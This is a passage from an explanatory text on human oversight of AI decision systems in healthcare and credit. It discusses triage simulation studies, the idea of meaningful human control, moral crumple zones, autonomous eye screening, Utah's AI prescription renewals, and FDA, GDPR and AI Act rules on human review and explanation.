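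Patients whose cases the AI decides may ask why nobody examined them. The AI may have been more likely than a clinician to place them correctly. But the AI also decides cases in which the clinician's advantage is smaller than *c*, such as the earlier patient's, where the AI was 90% likely to be right and the clinician 93%. A full explanation would tell this patient that the hospital judged an improvement of three percentage points too small to justify a clinician's time. That judgement is not among the model's reasons for choosing the ward, and the people who set *c* have to defend it.

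## AI that decides under human supervision

Under supervised autonomy, the AI places every patient, and the clinician neither approves each order nor receives the difficult cases. Any control the clinician has comes from decisions made before the patients arrive and changes made for later patients. The experiment behind our triage example compared this arrangement with two others in which the clinician makes more of the decision.

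### One task, three roles

In the simulation by van der Waa and colleagues, health professionals placed a steady stream of patients with help from an AI whose role changed from round to round.

At first, the AI recommended a place for each patient and showed the estimated chance of survival in every place, and the professional made all the decisions. To produce the recommendations, the researchers had asked ten people without medical expertise to place the same patients as if beds were unlimited. The AI recommended the most popular choice, or the next most popular if no bed was free. The explanations also came from these ten people. A feature attribution, for example, listed the five facts they had mentioned most often. The professional could see how confident the AI was, and anyone who went against its advice could see why it had not recommended their choice.

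In the next round the AI was an allocator. It used the scoring rule that gave our 58-year-old nurse 2.5 points, with preferences set by the professional in a short questionnaire. This asked whether to favour patients by age, profession, gender or having children. The AI placed most patients itself. When two had the same score and only one bed was left, it passed both to the professional, who could also take over any other patient. A contrastive explanation told the professional why a case did or did not involve a moral choice, and a feature attribution showed what lay behind the AI's own placements. (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) discuss the same role in firefighting, where an AI would leave the more morally sensitive decisions to people.)

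In the last round, the AI was autonomous. For each patient, it paused for a fixed time and then applied the same rule and the same questionnaire answers. The professional could ask for a feature attribution but could not stop a placement. When two patients tied for the last bed, the AI gave it to the first.

The rule was so crude that a patient's traits could outweigh the severity of their symptoms. Each of four preferences added or subtracted 0.25, so together they could raise or lower a score by a whole point, as much as the difference between average and severe symptoms. A patient with severe symptoms and none of the favoured traits scored 3 − 1 = 2 and went to the ward. A patient with average symptoms and three of the four traits scored 2 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 2.5 and went to intensive care. The rule also ignored general fitness, although fitness affected whether patients in the simulation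 recovered.

### What the professionals reported

Seven health professionals took part in the study, which was held in the Netherlands in November 2020. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each placed 16 patients alone and then 16 in each of the three roles while thinking aloud, and the researchers interviewed them about every round. The participants rated the realism of the task at about 76 out of 100.

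The participants felt most in control when the AI only advised them. They also felt strongly responsible for the patients in that round, at about 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5. Yet many changed their decision when the AI disagreed with them, and took its agreement as confirmation that they were right. They assumed the advice reflected what doctors generally do, and one said, "All those other doctors probably know best." The recommendations actually came from ten people with no medical training. Van der Waa and colleagues see a possible automation bias here, and the participants' mistake about the source of the advice makes that more plausible.

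The allocator saved time, and everyone liked being able to overrule it. But most found it hard to keep track of the patients. The professionals could no longer use a bed once the AI had filled it, so they felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own. Two people trusted the AI with its share and felt relieved of work. One deliberately left patients with it so that they would get care sooner. The professionals' sense of responsibility fell slightly, to about 4.2.

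Everyone was uncomfortable supervising. Several had lost the motivation to supervise, because patients went by too fast or because they themselves had no part in the decisions. None felt that answering the questionnaire had given them control, even though some noticed the AI following their answers.

In every round, the professionals considered the explanations useful when asked afterwards, but seldom read them during the task. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said of the autonomous AI. They learned more about that AI by watching what it did. This casts some doubt on the idea that explanations protect people from automation bias, since people who already trust the AI, or have no time to question it, may never open them.

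A study of seven people can show what may go wrong, but not how often. Everyone also did the rounds in the same order, so people were more tired as supervisors than they had been as advisees, and had just lost powers they had an hour earlier. The adviser used a different method to choose a place from the other two versions, so comparing the roles partly means comparing two AIs. The paper also gives conflicting counts of people's preferences, saying in one place that all seven preferred the adviser, in another that five ranked it first, and in a third that three preferred it. One person missed the allocator round because of a technical problem, yet the results describe seven people's experience of it. The dislike of the autonomous role is clearer, since six people ranked it last and the seventh liked it only if a human could overrule it.

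### The same roles in random order

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the first study's, repeated the comparison with 21 people from outside medicine. This time, participants completed a round alone before going through the three roles in random order, and the researchers measured their decisions as well as their opinions.

People's sense of control did not differ significantly between the roles, but the decisions did. An experienced ambulance nurse had judged in advance which placements complied with the triage guidelines. Compliance was highest when the person and the AI divided the patients, and next highest when the AI advised. When the AI made every decision, compliance was not significantly better than when people worked alone, and fewer patients survived than in the other two roles. Yet people felt less moral burden in that round than in any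 other.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the compliance figures. The nurse judged each patient separately, without considering how many beds were free. Some participants apparently sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed for someone sicker, which counted as a violation even though it may save lives.

The team also tried to measure whether placements reflected each person's stated values, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was close to zero in every round. The researchers attribute this to the questionnaire, which asked bluntly about age or marital status and may not have prompted careful thought. But the average was also close to zero, at −0.14, in the round where the AI applied those same answers. If the measure couldn't detect the values in a program that contained them, it is poor evidence of whether people followed theirs.

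### Tracking and tracing

If neither a person's sense of control nor a count of good decisions settles who is in control, we need another test. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control but rarely defined it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two necessary conditions.

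Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza about when people are responsible for their ordinary actions. According to this theory, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger, and still be unable to go. Someone under hypnosis may respond to reasons, but the reasons are the hypnotist's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

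The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. A system can give right answers without doing this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but it did so by checking for snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. To find out whether a system tracks something, we therefore have to ask what it would do if that thing were different.

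The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

It matters that the same person both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets one requirement for control, but nobody meets both. The same could happen in triage. The engineers might know that the scoring rule ignores fitness but consider placement a medical matter, while the senior doctor signs for the system and assumes that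 any triage tool considers fitness.

A system can meet both conditions and still do wrong by carrying out someone's bad intentions. The triage questionnaire, for example, let a professional favour men over women. The definition also leaves open whose reasons count. A hospital might reasonably want its software to follow hospital guidelines rather than the preferences of the clinician on shift. In that case, an AI that obeys the clinician perfectly is tracking the wrong person's reasons.

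*Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, applies the two conditions to clinical decision support. It takes tracking to mean, in practice, that a system can adjust its behaviour when it receives moral or factual input. This criterion is useful to a hospital because staff can test it by telling the system, for example, that the oxygen sensor was loose or that the patient has refused intensive care, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

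### Values set in advance

The professionals in the triage experiment told the AI their values and then watched it apply them. They did not feel in control, but that does not settle whether they were.

The definition does not rule it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a person can have control without taking part at the moment of action, because control can lie in an earlier decision. A drunk driver who can no longer steer is still responsible for an accident because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, people who write a will determine who gets their house, even though the will takes effect only after they die.

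How much control people feel they have is also a poor guide to how much they actually have. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022), a review of research on the sense of agency, reports that automation often reduces people's feeling that they caused an outcome. In a flight simulator, this feeling grew weaker as the autopilot did more to avoid a collision. But in a game where players moved a dot using controls that responded with a delay, they felt more in control when the computer secretly ignored their wrong commands, which made them more successful but gave them less control over the dot. Pagliari and colleagues point out that designers can deliberately create such illusions to keep operators engaged, and that this raises ethical questions.

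So the supervisors' discomfort doesn't show that they lacked control. The scoring rule is better evidence of how much they had. Their answers did change where patients went. If a professional who favoured patients under 60 had favoured older ones instead, our nurse would have gone to the ward. But the four answers covered only a small part of what a clinician would consider a reason, and nothing the clinician believed about fitness or a patient's own wishes could affect a placement. When two patients tied for the last bed, which was the moral problem the simulation was designed to produce, the autonomous AI gave it to the first, though the questionnaire had not asked anyone whether they agreed with that.

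By this standard, the professionals had some control over the easy placements and almost none over the hardest. The hospital could give them more control by showing them pairs of patients competing for one bed and asking them to choose. It could then show them how the resulting rule would have placed last month's patients before using it to place new ones. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest a similar method, called a consequential explanation, in which the system simulates a change to its instructions so that people exercising control in advance can see its effect.

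The feeling that matters for tracing is responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a legal duty to answer for a system is not enough if the people who have that duty don't regard its actions as their own, perhaps because they lack training or experience with the system. The supervisors in the first experiment did not feel responsible for the AI's decisions, and people who don't feel responsible have little reason to look for errors. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude from both experiments that control in advance contributes little to meaningful human control. That seems too strong, given how little the participants could specify in advance, but hospitals should not expect a questionnaire to make anyone feel responsible for the AI's later decisions.

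Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations could restore people's sense of agency and make them more willing to accept automated systems. This could help when people can actually intervene. When they can't, an explanation that makes a supervisor feel in control would increase their sense of responsibility without giving them any more power.

### Blame for the nearest person

People may blame a supervisor for a result that the supervisor had almost no power over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the person takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly argues that a human who is involved may still be unable to do anything, particularly when the system works much faster than they do.

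One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the readings the operators had suggested there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but they had acted on false information, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

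Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two fairly inexperienced pilots who were used to monitoring the aircraft had to fly it by hand. One of them raised the nose and the plane stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

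In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators found the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Days after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

Elish also gives a case where newspapers blamed the computer instead of its operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose. By the time the story became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and it was obvious that the operators could not have known. Elish infers that a moral crumple zone is most likely when an accident attracts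 immediate publicity and the operator appears to have had a chance to act.

Elish chose these famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often such blame occurs. They concern public blame, mainly in the US, rather than legal liability. But a triage supervisor would fit the description well. Suppose the AI places 200 patients during a shift, 10 of them wrongly, and the supervisor misses three patients for each explanation they read. They can examine 50 cases, which would include an average of 2.5 of the 10 errors. The hospital's records would show that a clinician was on duty for all 10 and could have pressed a "Why?" button to see an explanation.

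### Eye screening without a doctor's reading

Doctors already use AI that makes a medical decision alone. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause no symptoms until the damage is hard to treat, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images.

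Staff at a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software gives one of two results: send the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months. The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The FDA reported that the software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

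The AI has wide authority over a narrow question, and it doesn't treat anyone or look for other eye diseases. Its false alarms also get much more human checking than the cases it misses. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have more than mild disease. At the trial's accuracy, the device would refer about 87 of those 100 and about 95 of the other 900. A specialist would then examine everyone referred and find the false alarms, but nobody would examine the remaining 818 people, including the 13 whose disease the device missed.

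The FDA has since authorised similar systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. The main advantage of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, may be that more patients get examined. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf et al., 2024), everyone offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. The trial measured attendance, so it is stronger evidence for examining patients on the spot than for the AI's judgement. But without the AI, the clinic would have needed someone qualified to read the images immediately.

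Use of this kind of screening grew slowly at first. Wu and colleagues (2023) found about 15,000 claims for it in a large database of US insurance records up to mid-2023, a small number in a country where tens of millions of people have diabetes.

Michael Abràmoff, the eye doctor who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has argued that the makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its errors when doctors use it as intended. This would be the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the family doctor who offers the test can't check the result and wouldn't be held responsible as if they could.

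### Prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah through an AI chatbot. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. The Associated Press report *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that Utah waived the requirements for the programme and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

According to the ABC News version, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a patient confirms their identity online and answers the chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history. The chatbot looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it defers the decision by transferring the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

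News reports seem to disagree about whether doctors check the renewals. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, writes that the AI renews prescriptions "without a doctor". ABC News reports that doctors review every order. Both appeared on 6 July 2026, and the explanation is that the programme has phases:

| | Routine renewal | Request that needs more attention |
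|---|---|---|
| First phase | The AI handles the request, and a doctor reviews every order | A Doctronic doctor takes over |
| Planned next phase | The AI renews the prescription with no doctor reviewing the order | A Doctronic doctor takes over |

Patients don't have to see a doctor in either phase, and the company intends the second phase to operate without one. But "without a doctor" is a misleading description of the first phase. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

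A board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, also oversees the programme. A board like this supervises the system rather than individual patients, so a particular renewal could still go through without anyone checking it.

Even in the first phase, the AI's role depends on when the doctor reviews an order. If the doctor must approve it before it goes to the pharmacy, the AI is preparing an action for someone else to authorise, which is A2 on the gradient from A0 to A4. If the doctor reviews it afterwards, the AI is already acting alone, at A3, and the doctor is auditing it, so a dangerous combination of medicines could reach the patient before the doctor sees the order.

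Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in March to halt the programme. They warned that side effects and drug interactions can make automatic renewal risky. They had learned of the launch from the news, and Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the board, said officials had in effect told them "no, you don't have a say in it". Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years and pass examinations before they get a licence.

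The overseers reply that they have put many safeguards in place, such as the review of every order. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of the company, said the aim is to "meet patients where they need healthcare". He hopes AI will eventually also order tests and analyse the results, so that a doctor could look after thousands more patients.

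The safeguard addresses the board's medical objection only while doctors approve every order, because the board is warning about what happens once renewals become automatic. It may be a stronger answer to Bressman, because the first phase is a kind of examination. Whether that examination is rigorous enough depends on how many orders the doctors review, how carefully they review them, and what result would persuade the company or the state not to continue.

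The dispute also raises a problem under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires someone who understands both the system and its effects on patients, and who accepts responsibility for those effects. The overseers know about AI, but the licensing board, which knows about medicine, has no say. A doctor at the company could meet the condition, but would also have a commercial interest in expanding the programme.

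*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the experiment had grown by October to include pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### Explanations for many decisions

A clinician about to place a patient needs an explanation that is quick to read and specific to that patient. A supervisor usually reads the explanation after the AI has decided, when it can help the patient only if someone can still reverse the decision. For the supervisor, its main use is to show whether the system treats patients properly in general, and most explanations of a single decision do this poorly.

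In the nurse example, a supervisor can see from the attribution "symptoms 2, age 0.25, profession 0.25" that profession played a part, but not whether it plays too large a part across the hospital. To find out, the hospital could run the last 1,000 patients through the rule again without the profession term and count how many would have gone somewhere else. If only 3 would have, the preference hardly matters, but if 80 would have, doctors can look at those records and decide whether they still want it. This is a counterfactual explanation of the whole rule, which a supervisor could not assemble by pressing "Why?" during a shift.

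Supervisors also need to choose the right cases to examine. In the triage experiment, some people asked for an explanation only when they disagreed with the AI. Supervisors who do this can catch the AI's errors, but not the ones they would have made themselves. Similarly, an eye clinic can't learn how many people its device wrongly cleared by studying the patients the device referred. It has to ask a specialist to read a random sample of the images that the device passed as healthy.

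The sample has to be large because errors are rare. In the clinic above, the device missed 13 of the 818 people it cleared, or 1.6%. A specialist who rereads 100 of those results has about a 20% chance of finding no missed disease. If doctors review 300 prescription renewals and find no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, 100,000 automatic renewals would include about 1,000 serious errors. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, doctors would need to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a serious error, and the result would be evidence only about similar patients and medicines.

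These figures assume that the reviewer catches every error in the sample. A doctor who sees "renew" on the screen and agrees may be approving the suggestion without checking it. It would be safer for the reviewer to decide from the patient's record first and then compare that decision with the AI's, as the veterinary radiologists did when they read their X-rays before seeing the AI's output.

An audit also needs a record of the information the AI had. For each placement, the hospital would have to record the version of the rule, the patient's data at that moment, the number of free beds, and whether a tie-break decided the placement. Otherwise, auditors couldn't tell whether the AI sent a patient to the ward because their score was low or because the last intensive care bed had gone to someone who arrived a minute earlier. Only the second case gives doctors a reason to reconsider who should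 get the last bed.

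## What the law requires of human review and explanation

Which laws apply to a triage tool can depend on how well it explains its recommendations and whether a clinician really makes the decision. Under US device rules, it matters whether a health professional can check the reasons behind a recommendation. EU data protection rules depend on whether a human made the decision, and since a 2023 court ruling, a bank employee's signature has not been enough to show that one did.

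### Clinical software that escapes device regulation

In the US, software for diagnosing or treating patients is normally a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, interprets the four conditions, all of which software must meet to be exempt.

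| Condition | A triage adviser |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment | May use a single oxygen reading, but not hourly readings, which form a pattern |
| It displays or analyses medical information | May use symptoms and test results, but a bonus for working in medicine is doubtful, because accepted medical sources have to support its relevance to care |
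| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement | May list "intensive care or ward", but "intensive care" alone is normally too specific |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on it | Fails if the decision is urgent |

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language who the software is for, what information it uses, how it works, what data they used to develop it and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also list relevant facts about the patient and any missing information.

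One of the FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, qualifies because it names the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and reports any expected information missing from the record. A program that suggests what to do after a mammogram does not qualify, even though the decision isn't urgent and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases. It doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables influenced the recommendation, and a feature attribution would provide only the last of these.

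The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. For example, it regulates software that alerts staff to sepsis and an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre. The pandemic triage adviser is very similar to these, so it would be a medical device no matter how good its explanations were.

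The FDA cites only one paper, from 2004, for its claim that urgency increases automation bias. But the rule is consistent with the triage experiment, in which professionals seldom read the explanations because other patients were waiting.

Some of the tool's other functions could still be exempt. For instance, once the clinician has chosen intensive care, a function that offers standard admission orders based on clinical guidelines may be exempt if the clinician can review where the orders come from.

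The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let professionals do, not on what they do. Doctors could ignore the kidney program's explanations every time, and it would still not count as a device. However, the FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. The exemption's focus on intent is a weakness, because explanations help people catch errors only in some conditions. For exempt software, the professional's review takes the place of the FDA's, and professionals may not be doing that review.

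The exemption also doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. Utah's waivers for AI prescribing could not change that, because the device rules are federal.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The four statutory conditions did not change, but the FDA now applies them more leniently.

Under the 2022 version, software that gave one answer instead of a list was a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that such software still fails the test. The FDA is choosing not to regulate it and could reverse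 that choice without any change in the law. The concession would also help little in the hardest triage cases, where more than one placement is defensible.

The FDA also relaxed its position on risk estimates. Its 2022 guidance treated a probability or risk score for a specific disease as too specific to be exempt. The FDA has deleted that statement, and its examples of software it will not regulate now include a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It still regulates the same program if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance does not make clear how far into the future a prediction must extend to be exempt.

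The FDA also moved its discussion of urgency from the condition about recommendations to the condition about independent review. This affects the new concession, although Gonzalez and Newberger think it changes nothing in practice because urgent software was already a device. The FDA will overlook a single recommendation only if the software meets every other condition, and urgent software now fails the review condition as well. In an FDA briefing for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave this reason for still regulating the 24-hour prediction. They also gave it for regulating software that recommends care for back pain after an injury but not similar software for chronic back pain.

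Makers of decision-support software can now disclose less. The FDA asks for a summary with the most relevant information first and a level of detail that suits the user. This is sensible if users don't read long explanations, but a short summary may leave out what a doctor would need to find a mistake.

Critics disagree about whether the FDA demands too much or too little. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the revision but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

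### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.)

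The exceptions are narrower for health data. A hospital whose AI placed patients by itself could hardly ask each arriving patient for explicit consent, so it would normally need a law permitting automated placement for reasons of substantial public interest.

Because of the word "solely", companies could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in outline, citing trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied information to banks.

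The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

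In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review published by the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) says the bank employees had no meaningful part in these decisions because they systematically followed the score. The Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to be drawing strongly on it.

An agency's legal duties can therefore depend on how its customers use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, and another treats the same score as one fact among many. The score may be an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but not the second's, although the agency calculated it the same way for both.

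### The explanation a person is owed

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. An algorithm had rated a woman too great a financial risk for a mobile phone contract, and the company that assessed her refused to explain why, citing trade secrets as one reason. The court ruled that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually used to reach the result, according to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC.

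The Court held that neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling a loan applicant what income would have been enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

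The explanation has to describe how the company actually reached the result, so it must be faithful as well as plausible. BEUC argues that it should also let people recognise whether a company has broken the law, since a right to complain is little use to someone who can't tell what went wrong. A counterfactual may not do this. If the applicant's file contains somebody else's debt, the statement about income could be true without revealing the mistake. The applicant would also need to see which data the company had used.

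### The AI Act's rules on oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act sets additional rules for high-risk systems, which include software for assessing creditworthiness and for triaging emergency patients. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

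Awareness of automation bias may not protect much against it. In the trial described earlier, physicians trained in AI still diagnosed much less accurately when given flawed recommendations than when given correct ones.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as creditworthiness assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A triage adviser could belong to both groups, so a hospital would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

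The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14 but limited its reach. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only once their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for medical devices and some other products if existing product law gives equivalent protection. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They must support staff in learning about it, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

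Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes based on output from a high-risk AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists by use. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

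Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means, but Article 86 of the AI Act can cover a decision even if a human carefully considered it. A patient whom a clinician sent home based on a triage tool's output could therefore ask what part the tool had played. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so BEUC concludes that it does not apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does.

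The application date of Article 86 is harder to interpret. The postponement did not cover it, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit assessment, and that legislators could have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

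*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a four-level clinical autonomy scale for China. How much autonomy an AI has in making decisions would help determine what doctors must tell patients and who is liable for harm. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA sorts systems by a clinical autonomy scale.

### Rules that people cannot follow

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that many rules of this kind do harm. The paper examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. All of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and Green argues that the evidence is against this. People often follow bad advice from an algorithm, and when they overrule one, they often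 make the decision worse.

Green's more serious objection is that these rules legitimise bad systems. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that an official always makes the final decision, then blame the official when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its proposed oversight works. The agency would then have to open its justification and evidence to public review and get democratic approval before adopting the system.

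Barot's review for the French authority describes a study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. AI recommendations made almost no difference to their overall performance, which was worse than the AI's alone. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its advice did worse than those who did not. People can also distrust algorithms too much. In forecasting experiments, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to reject it in favour of human forecasts, even though the human error rate could be up to twice as high.

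Barot is more hopeful than Green and looks for conditions in which people judge better. Decision makers follow an algorithm more closely when they have very little time. They also have less reason to overrule it if their organisation would blame the algorithm for a mistake made by following it, but blame them for a mistake made by overruling it. In another study, doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Bad advice harmed their diagnoses whatever the label, so Barot suggests that the problem may be seeing any advice before forming a view, rather than deference to machines. A hospital or bank could change how much time its staff have, how it assigns blame and when staff see advice.

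The best defence of oversight rules is that a strict regulator could use Green's evidence to enforce them. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, so having a person present isn't enough. If experiments show that clinicians can't catch a triage tool's errors in the time they have, the tool arguably fails the requirement, and its maker has to redesign it or stop selling it for that purpose. Similarly, after the SCHUFA ruling, a bank can't avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer.

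Human review also lets people give a reviewer facts that the system lacks, such as proof that a debt belongs to somebody else. Average accuracy does not measure how well it serves this purpose. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did not benefit on average from the AI's predictions, but they made good use of clinical history that the AI had not seen.

This defence depends on regulators testing what reviewers can do. If they only check that the system has a stop button and that staff have attended a course on automation bias, Green's criticism still applies. His proposal to test oversight before a system is used would strengthen Article 14, and the article does not prevent regulators from asking for such a test.

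### Two loan officers

Suppose two loan officers at different banks each handle 1,000 applications, 800 from people with good credit scores and 200 from people with poor ones. One officer follows the score 99% of the time. The other reads each file, calls some applicants, lends to 40 people with poor scores and refuses 10 with good ones. The second officer departs from the score 50 times, and so still follows it 95% of the time.

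The overall percentages are nearly the same, and they don't show what happens to people with poor scores, which matters most under the SCHUFA ruling. If the 99% officer's ten departures were all loans to people with poor scores, 5% of those people got a loan. If they were all refusals of people with good scores, everyone with a poor score was refused. The officer who investigates gave loans to 20% of people with poor scores.

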